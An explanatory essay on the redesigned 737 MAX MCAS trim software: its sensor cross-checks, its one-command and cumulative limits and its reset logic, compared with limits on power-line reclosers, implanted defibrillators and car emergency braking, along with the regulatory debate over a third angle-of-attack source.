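No light shows that MCAS is acting normally, or that it is blocked until it is reset. Some of the many who commented on the alerts wanted a light, a message or a voice to announce each valid activation. The FAA refused, arguing that pilots can see and hear the trim wheels turn, that other signs already indicate a high angle of attack, and that one more alert could distract pilots from recovering.

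That argument is good for a real approach to a stall but weaker for a false activation, which was the commenters' concern. The trim wheels turn the same way in both cases, and a false high reading can also set off the stick shaker. The FAA's position therefore depends on false activations being rare and small enough for a pilot to handle without diagnosing them.

Latching off also has consequences after landing. Airlines may no longer carry passengers when the Speed Trim System, its failure light or either flight control computer is out of order, which the list of permitted defects used to allow. If the cross-computer monitor has tripped, a light marked STAB OUT OF TRIM comes on once the aircraft slows below 30 knots on the ground, in case the failed computer cannot report its own fault. In Boeing's early flight tests of the new software, this light came on because the two computers were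 using slightly different data, so Boeing had to revise the software again.

### The Lion Air fault in the new software

On Lion Air 610, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the takeoff run onward. With the new software, the stick shaker would still start as the nose lifted, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings would still be wrong. The crew would also see the AOA DISAGREE message. When the flaps came up two minutes later, the software would start comparing the sensors, detect a difference almost four times the limit, and latch MCAS off after the set delay. The pilots would see SPEED TRIM FAIL, and MCAS would issue none of the 26 or more nose-down commands that the flight recorder registered.

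MCAS would probably not act during the delay either. The left reading was already high before the flaps came up, so it would not rise through the threshold afterwards. The middle-value selector would also follow the lower vane's reading as the angle rose.

Even if all of this failed and MCAS acted on the left vane alone, it might move the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8, as its first command did that morning. The vane's reading would then stay high, which would keep MCAS from acting again, so the stabilizer would stay where the captain put it when he trimmed back. He would have to make one correction, with the stick shaker still going, instead of one about every 15 seconds as he did on the actual flight.

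The new rules might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The same fault had occurred the previous evening on Lion Air flight 043, and the captain's log entry was incomplete. With the new software, the computer would have stored its own record of the failure, and the airline would not have been allowed to dispatch the aircraft the next morning without first repairing the fault.

The Ethiopian fault would proceed similarly. When a vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor drops and turns the sensor to a high reading, which is why the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees. Its reading differed from the right sensor's by more than ten times the new limit.

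The FAA used tests in the engineering simulator as well as reasoning to assess these cases. Four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios. These included a vane with a 40-degree error, a vane that broke off just after the nose lifted, and a vane with an error too small for the monitor to catch. Four crews are enough to expose a gross problem but too few to show how often pilots in general would make a mistake.

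### When only one sensor is left

The one-command rule matters most after a sensor has failed in a way that the electronics can detect. If a wire breaks in the right sensor during cruise, for example, the right air data unit stops labelling its data as valid. The computers ignore that data but do not latch MCAS off. MCAS continues with the left sensor alone, without the comparison or the middle-value selection, since both need two valid readings. The pilots find out before the descent, when they check for hidden cautions and SPEED TRIM FAIL lights up.

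If a bird breaks off the left vane while the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, the reading jumps from low to high but is still labelled valid. MCAS has nothing left to check it against, so it starts to trim nose-down. The pilot can interrupt it with the trim switch, but after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may use the rest of its allowance if the reading is still increasing. The broken vane's reading stays high, so MCAS never resets. The pilot trims back or holds the column, and MCAS does not act again.

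In this case MCAS is blocked but not latched off, so it could act a second time if the damaged sensor were loose and its reading fell and rose again. The maximum command limit would then have to stop any build-up.

Several commenters, including the British pilots' association and Turkey's aviation authority, objected to leaving MCAS available after certain sensor failures. The FAA answered that a detected failure followed by an undetected one in the same flight is extremely improbable, the standard the rules set for catastrophic failures. Its engineers and pilots also analysed and tested the combination and found that a pilot could control the aircraft with the column, the trim switches or both.

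The second part of this answer is stronger. The probability is that low only if the two failures are unrelated, and a hailstorm or a flock of birds might damage both vanes. But a single command of limited size remains controllable whatever caused it. The agency makes the same point about two vanes that fail at the same time and in the same way. If both gave the same falsely high reading, MCAS would act only once.

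### What the independent board found

The Technical Advisory Board consisted of experts from NASA, the US Air Force and the Volpe Center (a government transport research centre), along with FAA specialists who had not worked on the MAX's original certification. Between May 2019 and October 2020, it reviewed Boeing's material and concluded that the redesign was safe and complied with the rules. The board was independent of the office that certified the aircraft, but it reported to the FAA and worked largely from documents and a simulator that Boeing supplied.

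The board learned that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations while developing the MAX and judged them "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", assuming the pilot would trim out each command completely. When the board's pilots flew the original logic with a false high reading, they had to pay considerable attention and use the trim switch repeatedly to control the pitch. This supports Boeing's decision to remove the repetition instead of only making each command smaller.

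The FAA's board also found gaps in the supporting analysis. Boeing had not formally considered combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, the panels on top of the wings that reduce lift, in its safety assessment. Its draft fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine, contained inconsistent probability estimates. Boeing supplied the missing work, and the board closed all 11 items it had required before the aircraft's return.

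In May 2019 the board reviewed how Boeing and its supplier Collins Aerospace had developed the software and had no complaints about the process. The board assumed that the software's requirements were complete, but they were not. The later safety analysis led Boeing to add cross-checks between the computers, and the suppliers' engineers had to modify the software. Software can follow its specification exactly and still be unsafe, as the old trim-switch reset was.

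The simulator did not move or reproduce the noise of a real cockpit, and the force needed to turn its trim wheels by hand was unrealistic. The board therefore asked Boeing for data on the wheels, which the crew of Ethiopian 302 had apparently been unable to turn. The first figures showed forces above 50 pounds within the aircraft's normal and operational limits. FAA rules set no numerical maximum for this force, only a general ban on requiring exceptional strength. The board accepted a later Boeing report that the forces met that standard.

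Four of the eight further recommendations that did not have to delay the aircraft's return were still open when the board finished. These four concerned the priority of the airspeed and angle-of-attack alerts, a possible extra step in a trim checklist, the training airlines worldwide would need, and whether pilots of all large airliners should have special training on trim.

The board's report and the FAA's review both date from 18 November 2020, before the new software had carried passengers. Some parts of the design are much easier to test in airline service than others. The sensor comparison runs on every flight once the flaps are up, so airlines would soon notice if it latched MCAS off without cause. The one-command rule matters only at angles of attack that an aircraft should never reach in normal flight, or after a rare combination of faults, so even many years without an incident would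 be weak evidence that it works well.

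## How much protection does a limit on interventions give?

A limit on interventions protects an aircraft only if it also limits what causes the harm. When a function moves the stabilizer by mistake, the harm comes mainly from the total mistrim and the work of correcting it. A limit on the number of commands caps both only if each command is small enough and the count does not keep resetting.

Three devices outside aviation have documented limits of this kind. An automatic recloser switches a power line back on after a fault has cut it off. According to the *Distribution Automation Handbook* from ABB, an electrical equipment maker, most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a flashover in a storm or contact with an animal, so it is usually worth trying the line again. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerously fast rhythm. Automatic emergency braking slows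 a car when the driver does not react to a likely collision.

### What a limit can restrict

| Limit on | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The movement in one command | Many small commands can add up |
| Count | The number of commands | The total still depends on the size of each command and on when the count restarts |
| Rate | The speed of movement, or how soon one command may follow another | The harm arrives later but can still grow |
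| Duration | How long one command may last | The function can act again |
| Cumulative movement | The total movement, or the distance from a starting position | The function may keep acting as long as someone keeps undoing its work |

A rate limit mainly gives people time. In the Hongqi HS7, a Chinese car, emergency braking does not activate within 20 seconds of the last warning, so a faulty sensor could trigger it at most about three times a minute. A driver could put up with that long enough to work out what was wrong, but the repeated braking would never stop on its own.

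Duration limits can end an intervention before the danger is over. Kia's owner's manual page *Stopping vehicle and ending brake control* tells drivers to press the brake pedal immediately after emergency braking stops the car, because the system releases the brakes about two seconds later.

Each of these limits also needs a rule for what happens after the function reaches it. The function can reset automatically or latch off, and some equipment allows both. According to a relay manual on ManualsLib's *Control Elements* page, a recloser that has locked out can be released by an operator's command, by closing the breaker by hand, or by the breaker staying closed for a preset time.

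### How commands add up

Suppose that each false command moves the stabilizer nose-down by $d$ degrees, that the pilot then trims back by $c$ degrees, and that the function never undoes its own movement. After $n$ commands and $n$ corrections, the mistrim is

$$n(d - c)$$

If the pilot removes less trim than the function adds, the mistrim grows until the stabilizer reaches its mechanical stop. Just before each correction, the mistrim is higher by $c$.

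In this invented example, each command moves the stabilizer by 2 degrees, the pilot reverses half a degree after each one, and the pilot can hold up to 5 degrees of mistrim with the column alone. The mistrim peaks at 2 degrees after the first command, then at 3.5, 5 and 6.5 degrees after the next three, so the fourth command takes the aircraft beyond what the pilot can hold. If the commands come 15 seconds apart, that happens about 45 seconds after the first one.

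A limit of $N$ commands caps the mistrim at $Nd$, even if the pilot takes back nothing. With a limit of two, the worst case is 4 degrees, which the pilot can still hold. But if the limit applies to each event and a faulty signal produces $k$ events, the function may issue $kN$ commands, and the worst case rises to $kNd$. The table shows the highest mistrim in this example when a false reading stays high long enough for six commands, and when it crosses the threshold six separate times:

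| Design | Reading stays high | Reading crosses six times |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.5° | 9.5° |
| One command per event | 2° | 9.5° |
| Two commands per flight, then latched off | 3.5° | 3.5° |
| One command per event, latched off at 4° from the starting position | 2° | 4° |

The one-command rule protects very well against a steady false reading, but it gives no protection against one that keeps crossing the threshold, because each crossing counts as a new event. Only a limit that carries over from one event to the next protects against both.

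Engineers can apply a cumulative limit either to the total movement the function has commanded or to the surface's displacement from its starting position, as in the redesigned MCAS. If the pilot fully undoes each 2-degree command, a 4-degree limit on total commanded movement still stops the function after two commands. A 4-degree limit on displacement never stops it, because the stabilizer keeps returning to its starting position. The displacement limit keeps the aircraft controllable but does not limit the pilot's workload. The captain of Lion Air 610 mostly kept up with 21 commands, and a displacement limit might have allowed all of them.

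The formula also treats the pilot's correction as constant, which is pessimistic for some pilots. If a pilot instead removes a fixed fraction $f$ of the mistrim after each command, the peak approaches $d/f$ instead of growing forever. With 2-degree commands, the peak approaches 4 degrees for a pilot who removes half of the mistrim each time and 10 degrees for one who removes a fifth. Boeing originally assumed that pilots would trim all the way back, which corresponds to $f = 1$. Short presses of the trim switch are much closer to a small constant correction $c$.

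Heat in a power line accumulates in a similar way. Each time a recloser switches a faulty line back on, the fault current heats the conductor, which cools only partly before the next attempt. ABB therefore converts the whole sequence into one equivalent period of continuous current:

$$t_{eq} = t_1 e^{-t_0/\tau} + t_2$$

$t_1$ is the time the fault current flows before the long pause, $t_0$ is the length of the pause, $t_2$ is the time the current flows afterwards, and $\tau$ describes how slowly the line cools. In ABB's example, the current flows for a total of 0.6 seconds, stops for 120 seconds, then flows for another 0.9 seconds. With a cooling constant of six minutes, this heats the line as much as 1.3 seconds of continuous current. But the line can carry 5.1 kiloamperes for only one second, and the fault current can reach 6 kiloamperes. Because heating grows with the square of the current,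 the line can carry 6 kiloamperes for only about 0.7 seconds. Two attempts would therefore damage the line even though they are within the count limit. ABB solves this by preventing large fault currents from triggering the second attempt.

### Why the reset condition is the weakest part

A limit of $N$ commands allows another $N$ after each reset. If the fault can also cause the reset, the limit has no effect. The original MCAS had this flaw because its false commands led pilots to use the trim switch, which reset the limit.

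Reclosers could have the same flaw if engineers set their timers badly. If the line stays on for a set "reclaim time" after an attempt, the device treats the attempt as a success and resets its count. Suppose the reclaim time is five seconds, but the protection takes eight seconds to detect a small fault and cut the line off again. The count would reset before each cutoff, and a recloser limited to two attempts would keep trying indefinitely. ABB's rule of thumb is to make the reclaim time longer than the longest delay of any protection function involved.

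Reclosers also respond to human intervention in the opposite way to the original MCAS, by becoming less likely to act. When someone closes the breaker by hand and the line trips again, the fault is probably permanent. A modern recloser detects that the breaker was closed manually and blocks automatic reclosing until the reclaim time has passed.

Every kind of reset condition has its own weakness:

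- A reset that waits for the reading to return to normal depends on the sensor that may have failed.
- A timed reset fails if the fault takes longer to show itself than the timer runs.
- A reset through the operator's normal controls can happen without the operator intending it.
- Switching the power off and on restores the function whether or not anyone has repaired it.

Cars use the last of these. In a 2022 Ram, according to Mopar, the manufacturer's parts and service brand, automatic braking switches off after four braking events in one key cycle, the time between turning the ignition on and off. A car with a faulty sensor would be allowed four more braking events on the next trip. According to the manual, the limit is meant to discourage owners from testing the system, so it would be wrong to treat it as a safeguard against faulty sensors.

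A cumulative limit also has a reset condition, because the function eventually replaces the reference position from which the limit is measured. Suppose the function in the illustrative example records a new reference while 3 degrees of mistrim remain. It could then add another 4 degrees, for a total of 7, without ever moving more than 4 degrees from its current reference. The redesigned MCAS reduces this risk by waiting before it discards its reference, but the protection still depends on someone trimming the aircraft before then.

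Designers can test a reset condition by tracing a fault from start to finish, including the pilot's likely response, and checking whether any step would satisfy the condition. Such an analysis, done on paper, would have revealed the flaw in the original trim-switch reset. A function that latches off until landing passes this test most easily.

### Separate thresholds and waiting times

A function that switches on and off at the same threshold counts each small fluctuation across it as a separate event. Suppose the threshold is 14 degrees and a vibrating vane's reading goes from 13 to 15 degrees and back every second. The function counts 30 events in half a minute, so a limit of one command per event would allow 30 commands and give almost no protection.

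The usual remedy is hysteresis, where the function switches on at one threshold and resets at a lower one. If it activates at 14 degrees but resets only at 10, fluctuations smaller than that gap can no longer reset it, and the same vibration counts as a single event. A loose vane that swings between 8 and 16 degrees can still reset it, so hysteresis does not replace a cumulative limit.

Widening the gap further makes false resets rarer but delays genuine ones. If the aircraft recovers only to 11 degrees before the pilot pulls up again, the function stays blocked during a second real approach to the stall.

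A monitor that compares sensors or computers must wait before it trips, for a similar reason. Brief disagreements are normal in gusts and turns, and a monitor that tripped at each one would keep switching off a healthy function. But if the function moves the surface at a rate $r$ and the monitor waits for a time $w$, the surface moves by $rw$ before the monitor stops it. A full low-speed MCAS command takes about nine seconds, and the AOA DISAGREE message appears only after more than ten. If Boeing had used the same delay in a monitor that shut MCAS off, an entire false command could have finished first.

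The waiting time also reduces the safety margin. If the pilot can hold a mistrim of $M$, the cumulative limit can be at most $M - rw$, and must be lower still if the pilot needs some elevator left for manoeuvring.

When two protections cover the same fault, engineers usually set the backup to act slightly later than the primary one. The new MAX software duplicates the function of the mechanical switches that stop the stabilizer from moving against the column. According to the FAA, Boeing set the software's thresholds outside those of the switches so that it does not interfere with them but still works if a switch fails.

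### How many interventions to allow

A limit set too low can stop the function during a real danger, and one set too high lets an error build up. Defibrillators provide the best data on this choice because they record every shock.

In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, a registry of patients with a newer type of defibrillator, one shock ended 57 of 61 dangerous episodes. Two episodes needed two shocks and two needed three. A limit of one shock would therefore have covered 93% of the episodes, a limit of two 97%, and a limit of three all of them. Over the five years of follow-up in *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, the first shock ended 90% of 310 episodes, and 98% ended successfully overall. But a few patients need far more shocks. *The Impact of the Spatial Distribution of Ventricular Extrasystoles*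 includes a patient who went into fibrillation while swimming and needed 11 shocks, five more than a limit of six would have allowed.

Power lines show the same pattern. ABB cites a year of fault reports from 59 Finnish utilities, in which second and third attempts to restore power worked on some lines, but each helped much less than the one before.

Each failure is also evidence about the cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of faults on a line are temporary and that each attempt clears a temporary fault with a probability of 80%:

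| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the fault is permanent | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 72% |
| 1 | 36% | 51% |
| 2 | 74% | 21% |
| 3 | 93% | 5% |

A function should stop intervening once the expected benefit of another attempt no longer exceeds its expected harm. The best limit therefore depends on the possible harm of an attempt as well as its chance of success.

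The Australian state of Victoria considered changing the number for this reason after the bushfires of 2009. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission wanted interim measures to reduce fires started by power lines, since its larger recommendations would take time. In a recommendation reproduced by the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, it proposed switching off reclosing on single-wire rural lines for the six weeks of greatest risk each fire season. It also proposed allowing 22-kilovolt lines only one attempt on days with a total fire ban. The Powerline Bushfire Safety Taskforce's *Final Report* (2011) explains that the state then set up a body to work out how to carry this out. A failed attempt is much more dangerous on a dry, windy day, even though the chance of success may be no lower.

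This reasoning only partly applies to aircraft. It is usually clear whether a recloser's attempt worked, because the line stays on if it did. If MCAS trims nose-down and the measured angle of attack remains high, the sensor may be wrong, but the pilot may also still be pulling toward a real stall. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it is with a recloser, and stopping does more harm if the danger is real.

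If a function moves a control surface by $d$ with each command and the pilot can hold a mistrim of $M$, the number of commands left in place must not exceed $M/d$. In the earlier example this is 2.5, so the limit has to be two. If the aircraft might genuinely need help five times in one flight, no per-flight limit on commands of that size can both allow that help and keep the mistrim within what the pilot can hold. The designer has to make each command smaller, have the function reverse its movement after each event, or count commands by event and add a cumulative limit. Boeing chose the second and third options.

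Two hospital cases show why a total count cannot distinguish a fault from a real need. *105 Inappropriate ICD Shocks in a Patient with Dilated Cardiomyopathy* (Georgi, Neuß and colleagues, 2019) describes a 76-year-old woman in Germany whose defibrillator misread electrical noise, probably from damaged insulation on the wire to her heart. It gave her 105 unnecessary shocks in 219 minutes and stopped only when its battery was empty. The noise came in bursts, so a limit per episode may give little protection against such a fault if the device counts each burst as a new episode.

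*A Recalcitrant Electrical Storm and Implantable Defibrillator Exhaustion* (Kontogiannis, Georgiopoulos and colleagues, 2019) describes a 60-year-old man in Greece who needed even more shocks, for a real emergency. His heart kept returning to life-threatening rhythms, and his device delivered 124 shocks in about an hour and a half before its battery also ran out. A limit of 20 shocks in total would have spared the woman most of hers, but it would have stopped the man's treatment before he reached the hospital or soon afterwards. Counting shocks could not have distinguished the false signal in her case from the true one in his.

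### Who takes over, and how quickly

| Device | Typical limit | Who takes over | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line recloser | A preset number of attempts | Control-room operators and repair crews | Minutes or longer |
| Implanted defibrillator | A programmed number of shocks, such as six | Emergency or hospital staff, if they are present | A few minutes at most if the heart is still fibrillating |
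| Emergency braking in a car | Four braking events per key cycle | The driver | Seconds at the next hazard |

The recloser has the easiest handover because it leaves the line switched off. Customers have no power, but current no longer flows into a broken wire, and the operators can decide what to do next. The *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review* (2022), published by Ontario's safety regulator, the Electrical Safety Authority, includes an older survey of 11 power distributors. Eight inspected the line or its fault indicators before restoring service, and eight divided the line into sections to find the fault. Of the eight that gave a waiting time before trying the line again, five waited between 31 and 60 seconds and two waited longer. The review found no law or code in Canada or the United States that sets these intervals, although the engineering association IEEE (2022) publishes a guide to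 accepted practice.

Requiring people to check every fault would be impractical. In a 1962 case that the Ontario review summarizes, a US court noted that circuit breakers on a system the size of the Tennessee Valley Authority's operated about 1,000 times a week. The court reasoned that if the utility had to investigate each interruption, its staff would spend all their time patrolling lines. Automatic attempts deal with the many brief faults, so people have to check only the persistent ones.

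A defibrillator can safely stop delivering shocks only if the shocks were unnecessary. The Greek patient was in intensive care when his defibrillator's battery ran out, and the staff shocked him with an external device within minutes. The German patient's carers mistook her shocks for muscle pain, partly because a stroke had left her unable to explain what was happening. A magnet placed over the device could have suppressed the shocks at any time, but knowing about the magnet may not be enough. *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* (Morrison, Voleti and Cannizzaro, 2023) describes an emergency team that placed one on a patient's chest without effect and had to add a second.

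A driver's position is closer to a pilot's, since both are already controlling the vehicle when the automatic function stops. The Ram's limit disables only the braking part of the system, and the vehicle otherwise drives normally. The driver may not notice that the function is off until the next emergency, when there is no time for a handover. A pilot may also have to correct the mistrim that MCAS leaves when it stops.

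### What counting cannot fix

Even a limit of one does not help if the first intervention is too strong. *Life‐threatening and life‐saving inappropriate implantable cardioverter defibrillator shocks* (Pérez‐Rodon, Doiny and colleagues, 2017) describes a woman whose defibrillator wire had slipped into the wrong chamber of her heart. Her doctors had programmed the device to give up to six shocks, the first at 15 joules and the rest at 36. The device mistook a fast but survivable rhythm in the upper chambers for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. Its first shock then caused real ventricular fibrillation, and she lost consciousness. The third shock, also triggered by the misreading, happened to restore her heartbeat. She might have died if the device had been limited to one or two shocks, although a limit of zero would have prevented the ventricular fibrillation.

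Interventions within the limit can also harm someone the designers did not have in mind. In a case that reached Michigan's Supreme Court in 2004, the back of a dump truck touched an overhead line, and current ran through the wet ground to a man standing seven feet away. The recloser switched the line back on three times before locking out, as designed, and the shocks burned him. The court ruled for the utility because the utility could not have anticipated the accident, but a lower limit would still have meant fewer shocks.

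A single command must be small enough to be safe at every speed and loading where the function can act, and from any position the surface might plausibly start in. A 2-degree movement may be harmless from a trimmed position but dangerous when the pilot is already holding against 4 degrees of mistrim. This is another reason to measure the surface's position as well as count commands.

Limiting the number of interventions also does not correct the false reading, so other systems continue to use it. On Lion Air 610, stopping MCAS after one command would not have silenced the stick shaker or corrected the captain's displays.

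The difference is measurable in defibrillators. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* studied patients whose heart wires had failed, and compared devices that could detect the failure and raise an alert with devices that could not. Three of the 35 patients with the alert received unnecessary shocks, compared with 16 of the 59 without it. Patients who were shocked received an average of one shock each with the alert and 11 without it. The study was small and looked back at existing cases, so the exact benefit is uncertain, but an average of 11 is hard to attribute to chance alone. Checking the signal reduced both the number of patients shocked and the number of shocks each received, whereas a limit on shocks can help only after the first one.

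## What does the aircraft lose when the function stops, and would better sensing avoid it?

Stopping a function early reduces its *availability* (readiness when needed) to improve its *integrity* (freedom from wrong actions). The original MCAS had high availability but poor integrity because it kept acting on a single vane's reading even when that reading was wrong. The redesigned MCAS puts integrity first by switching off and staying off when its two vanes disagree, even though one of them is probably still correct.

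### How the number of sensors affects the trade

Suppose each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance per flight (an invented figure) of developing a false high reading that the electronics still label as valid, and that vanes fail independently.

| Design | Chance per flight of acting on a false reading | Chance per flight of losing the function |
|---|---|---|
| One vane | 1 in 100,000 | None from this fault |
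| Two vanes, stop if they disagree | At most 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 50,000 |
| Three vanes, follow the majority | At most 1 in 3.3 billion | At most 1 in 3.3 billion |

A second vane nearly eliminates false commands, but a fault in either vane then stops the function. A third vane makes that loss extremely rare. It also slightly raises the upper bound on false commands, because any of three pairs of vanes could be wrong together.

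With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. If the left vane reads 24 degrees and the right one reads 4, the aircraft may be close to a stall or flying normally. A function that relies on the wrong sensor will either push the nose down unnecessarily or fail to act near a real stall. Stopping is safer as long as the pilot can fly without the function. If a third source reads 5 degrees, the computer can discard the 24 and keep the function running.

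Engineers call a design fail-passive if the function stops after a fault without disturbing the aircraft much, and fail-operational if it keeps working after a single fault. The redesigned MCAS is only roughly fail-passive, because when the maximum command limit latches MCAS off, the stabilizer may be out of trim, and the pilot then has to compensate with the column.

In its 2020 directive on the MAX, the FAA names neither design but gives a test for choosing between them. A system may stop after a single failure if the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely without it. Otherwise, the system must keep working. The case for letting MCAS stop therefore depends on how well the MAX flies without it.

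### What is missing after MCAS latches off

If the vanes disagree, the whole Speed Trim System shuts off and stays off, so in manual flight the stabilizer moves only when the pilot moves it. The pilots keep their electric trim switches and, in most cases, the autopilot and autothrottle. They lose the small trim movements that tend to restore the speed and, near a stall, the extra column force that MCAS would have produced.

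Other signs of an approaching stall remain. The airspeed display shows amber and then red-and-black bands, a marker shows how much further the nose can rise, and the stick shaker starts at a higher angle of attack than MCAS does. A separate system, the Elevator Feel Shift, changes the force on the column when it identifies a stall, without using the stabilizer.

But several of these signs depend on the same vanes. If the left vane sticks at a high reading, the captain's stick shaker runs continuously and his airspeed may be wrong, so he loses much more than MCAS. The first officer's instruments use the right vane and still work. In its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes that successive generations of the 737 have made more systems dependent on angle-of-attack data, and that both the NG and the MAX rely heavily on the crew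 to manage the failure of one vane.

### Why the MAX may fly without a function it needs for certification

The MAX does not meet the handling rules without MCAS, yet its pilots may fly for hours with MCAS latched off because the rules set a different standard after a failure. When everything works, the aircraft must meet every handling requirement, and the manufacturer may count on an augmentation function to do so. After a failure, the aircraft must still be capable of continued safe flight and landing. The FAA compares this to a twin-engine airliner, which meets all the rules with both engines running and must still be able to land safely with one.

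The regulation on augmentation systems sets three conditions that must hold after any single failure:

- The pilot can control the aircraft safely when the failure occurs, at the worst speed and altitude within the operating limits.
- The aircraft still meets the rules on control and manoeuvring within a practical range of conditions, which the flight manual describes.
- Its trim, stability and stall behaviour remain good enough for continued safe flight and landing.

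*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a critique on the website of the US Senate's commerce committee, quotes this regulation to argue that the original MCAS broke it, because a single vane failure led to unsafe flight and the flight manual did not adequately describe the function. On that reading, the same rule that allows MCAS to stop should have kept the original version out of service. The original failed the test because of what it did after a fault. Since the redesign stops instead, passing depends mainly on showing that the aircraft is safe when MCAS does nothing.

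The FAA's flight tests included flights with MCAS failed, and the agency found the MAX stable with and without it. Without MCAS, a pilot who gets too close to a stall can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. The FAA also found that the MAX is not prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the timing of a pilot's corrections makes the aircraft's motion worse. This was true whether MCAS was available, unavailable or falsely activated.

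EASA reached the same conclusion from its own flight tests. It describes MCAS as having a limited role, which is to provide the required stability margins in certain conditions. Although EASA had approved the original MAX in 2017, by 2021 it was severely critical of Boeing's safety process, so its agreement is still some evidence for the conclusion.

### How the probabilities combine

Losing MCAS matters only if the aircraft also reaches a high angle of attack, in manual flight with the flaps up, before it lands. Suppose MCAS latches off on 1 flight in 50,000 and a MAX meets those conditions on 1 flight in a million. If the two events are unrelated, both happen on 1 flight in 50 billion.

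However, the fault and a high angle of attack are probably related. A bird strike that latches MCAS off may also start a false stall warning and corrupt one pilot's airspeed reading, and a crew dealing with both is more likely to fly too slowly or pull up too hard. If the fault makes a high angle of attack 1,000 times more likely, the two coincide on 1 flight in 50 million, or once in 100 million flight hours for two-hour flights. That rate would be within the limit for a hazardous failure but ten times the limit for a catastrophic one.

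The probabilities are therefore sufficient only if a high angle of attack without MCAS is survivable, and the evidence for that comes from the flight tests.

Outsiders cannot check either part in detail. Commenters on the draft directive asked for data on the aircraft's stall behaviour and the MCAS fault trees. The FAA refused because the data belonged to Boeing and US law protects trade secrets. It added that manufacturers might share less with the agency if it published such data. That may be true, but it leaves the public relying on two regulators that had both approved the original design.

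### The objections to leaving MCAS out

The FAA received about 230 submissions on the draft. Some commenters, including the families of those who died on Ethiopian 302, wanted an aircraft that did not need MCAS. They suggested smaller engines, longer landing gear, engine housings that produce no lift, or a change to the elevator system. They also asked how much instability the FAA would tolerate in an airliner with its augmentation switched off.

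The FAA answered that it assesses the designs manufacturers submit and does not prescribe others, that augmentation systems are common on modern airliners, and that the MAX is stable without MCAS. This answers the question about instability but does not address the preference for an airframe that meets the rules without such a system, which would remove the trade-off between integrity and availability. The FAA regarded that as a choice for Boeing, and the regulations support that view.

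Thirty comments were about the number of sensors. The families, the British pilots' association and many others argued that MCAS needed at least three angle-of-attack values, so that it could discard a wrong one and continue. Some would have accepted a calculated value as the third. The FAA applied its test again and concluded that the rules do not require MCAS to keep working after losing a sensor, because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

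Another proposal was to give each flight control computer its own vane and let the pilots switch between computers, so that MCAS would remain available after one vane failed. But the FAA pointed out that this would remove the comparison between vanes and let a single bad vane activate MCAS, as in the original design. It would also give the pilots more work, possibly with too little time to do it.

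The FAA's replies establish that two sensors are enough for the aircraft to comply, but they leave open whether a third source would help. The European regulator went further on this point.

### What Europe asked for

In September 2020, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said that Boeing had agreed to add a third source of angle-of-attack data, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Sees 737 MAX Approval In November*. The next month he said the changes already made were enough for the aircraft to return to service. The third source, a "synthetic sensor" in software, would take another 20 to 24 months, Fortune (2020) reported.

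EASA thus agreed with the FAA that the lack of a third source did not make the MAX unsafe. Its report presents the improvement as a way to reduce the crew's workload after a vane failure and make the aircraft less dependent on its vanes. Boeing was to build it into the MAX 10 from the start of production and retrofit it to MAX aircraft already in service.

EASA was stricter than the FAA in other respects. It issued its own directive (2021) instead of adopting the American one. It also banned the MAX from a category of approaches that require very precise navigation, because simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could fly them accurately enough after a vane or other air data sensor failed.

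### How software can act as a third source

An estimate of the angle of attack does not require another vane. With the wings level and in still air, the angle of attack $\alpha$ is roughly the difference between the nose's angle above the horizon, $\theta$, and the angle of the flight path, $\gamma$:

$$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma, \qquad \sin\gamma = \frac{\text{vertical speed}}{\text{airspeed}}$$

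For example, an aircraft flying at 250 knots and climbing at 1,800 feet a minute has a flight path about 4.1 degrees above the horizon. If its nose is 6 degrees up, its angle of attack is about 1.9 degrees, so a vane reading of 23 degrees must be wrong.

The estimate is less exact than a healthy vane. Rising air at 10 feet per second would increase the true angle by about 1.4 degrees, and the formula would miss it. But the estimate only has to be good enough to show which of two very different readings is false. It also has different weaknesses from a vane, which matters because ice or hail could damage two or three vanes in the same way and make the majority wrong. In the earlier example, if one vane failure in a thousand also affected the other vane similarly, both would give the same false reading on about 1 flight in 50 million, 200 times as often as if they failed independently.

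US law calls the new MAX system "synthetic" too, but Boeing's public description is of something different from this formula. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the enhanced angle-of-attack system consists mainly of five monitors in the air data system, which check whether each vane behaves as a healthy one would. The company describes three kinds of check:

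- As the aircraft pitches up to lift off, a healthy vane turns briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has built up enough speed, the airflow turns the vane back to near zero.
- After a collision with a bird, a vane may turn to a very high value and lose the electric current that heats it.

These checks can identify the faulty vane even though there are only two, because they compare each vane's data with known physical behaviour as well as with the other vane's data. When a monitor finds a fault, the software either stops the data from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. An AOA FAIL message on the pilots' main displays shows whether the fault is in the left or right vane.

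In 2020 Turkey's aviation authority, Ethiopian Airlines and others had already asked the FAA to have the aircraft reject a vane's data in several situations. One was a heater failure combined with a sudden jump in the reading, which the flight recorder on Ethiopian 302 captured. They also proposed comparing each vane's reading with a calculated angle. The FAA declined, saying that its rules did not require such detection and that the aircraft already had an alert for heater failures. Boeing's bird-strike monitor now checks for a similar combination of heater failure and sudden jump.

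The faulty vane on each accident aircraft should fail these checks. A vane with an error of 21 degrees, like Lion Air 610's, could not settle near zero as the aircraft gained speed. If the software blocks the bad data in time, it also prevents the false stall warning and false airspeed, which the 2020 software did not. If the monitors miss a fault, the pilots can silence the stick shaker with a switch that Boeing has added.

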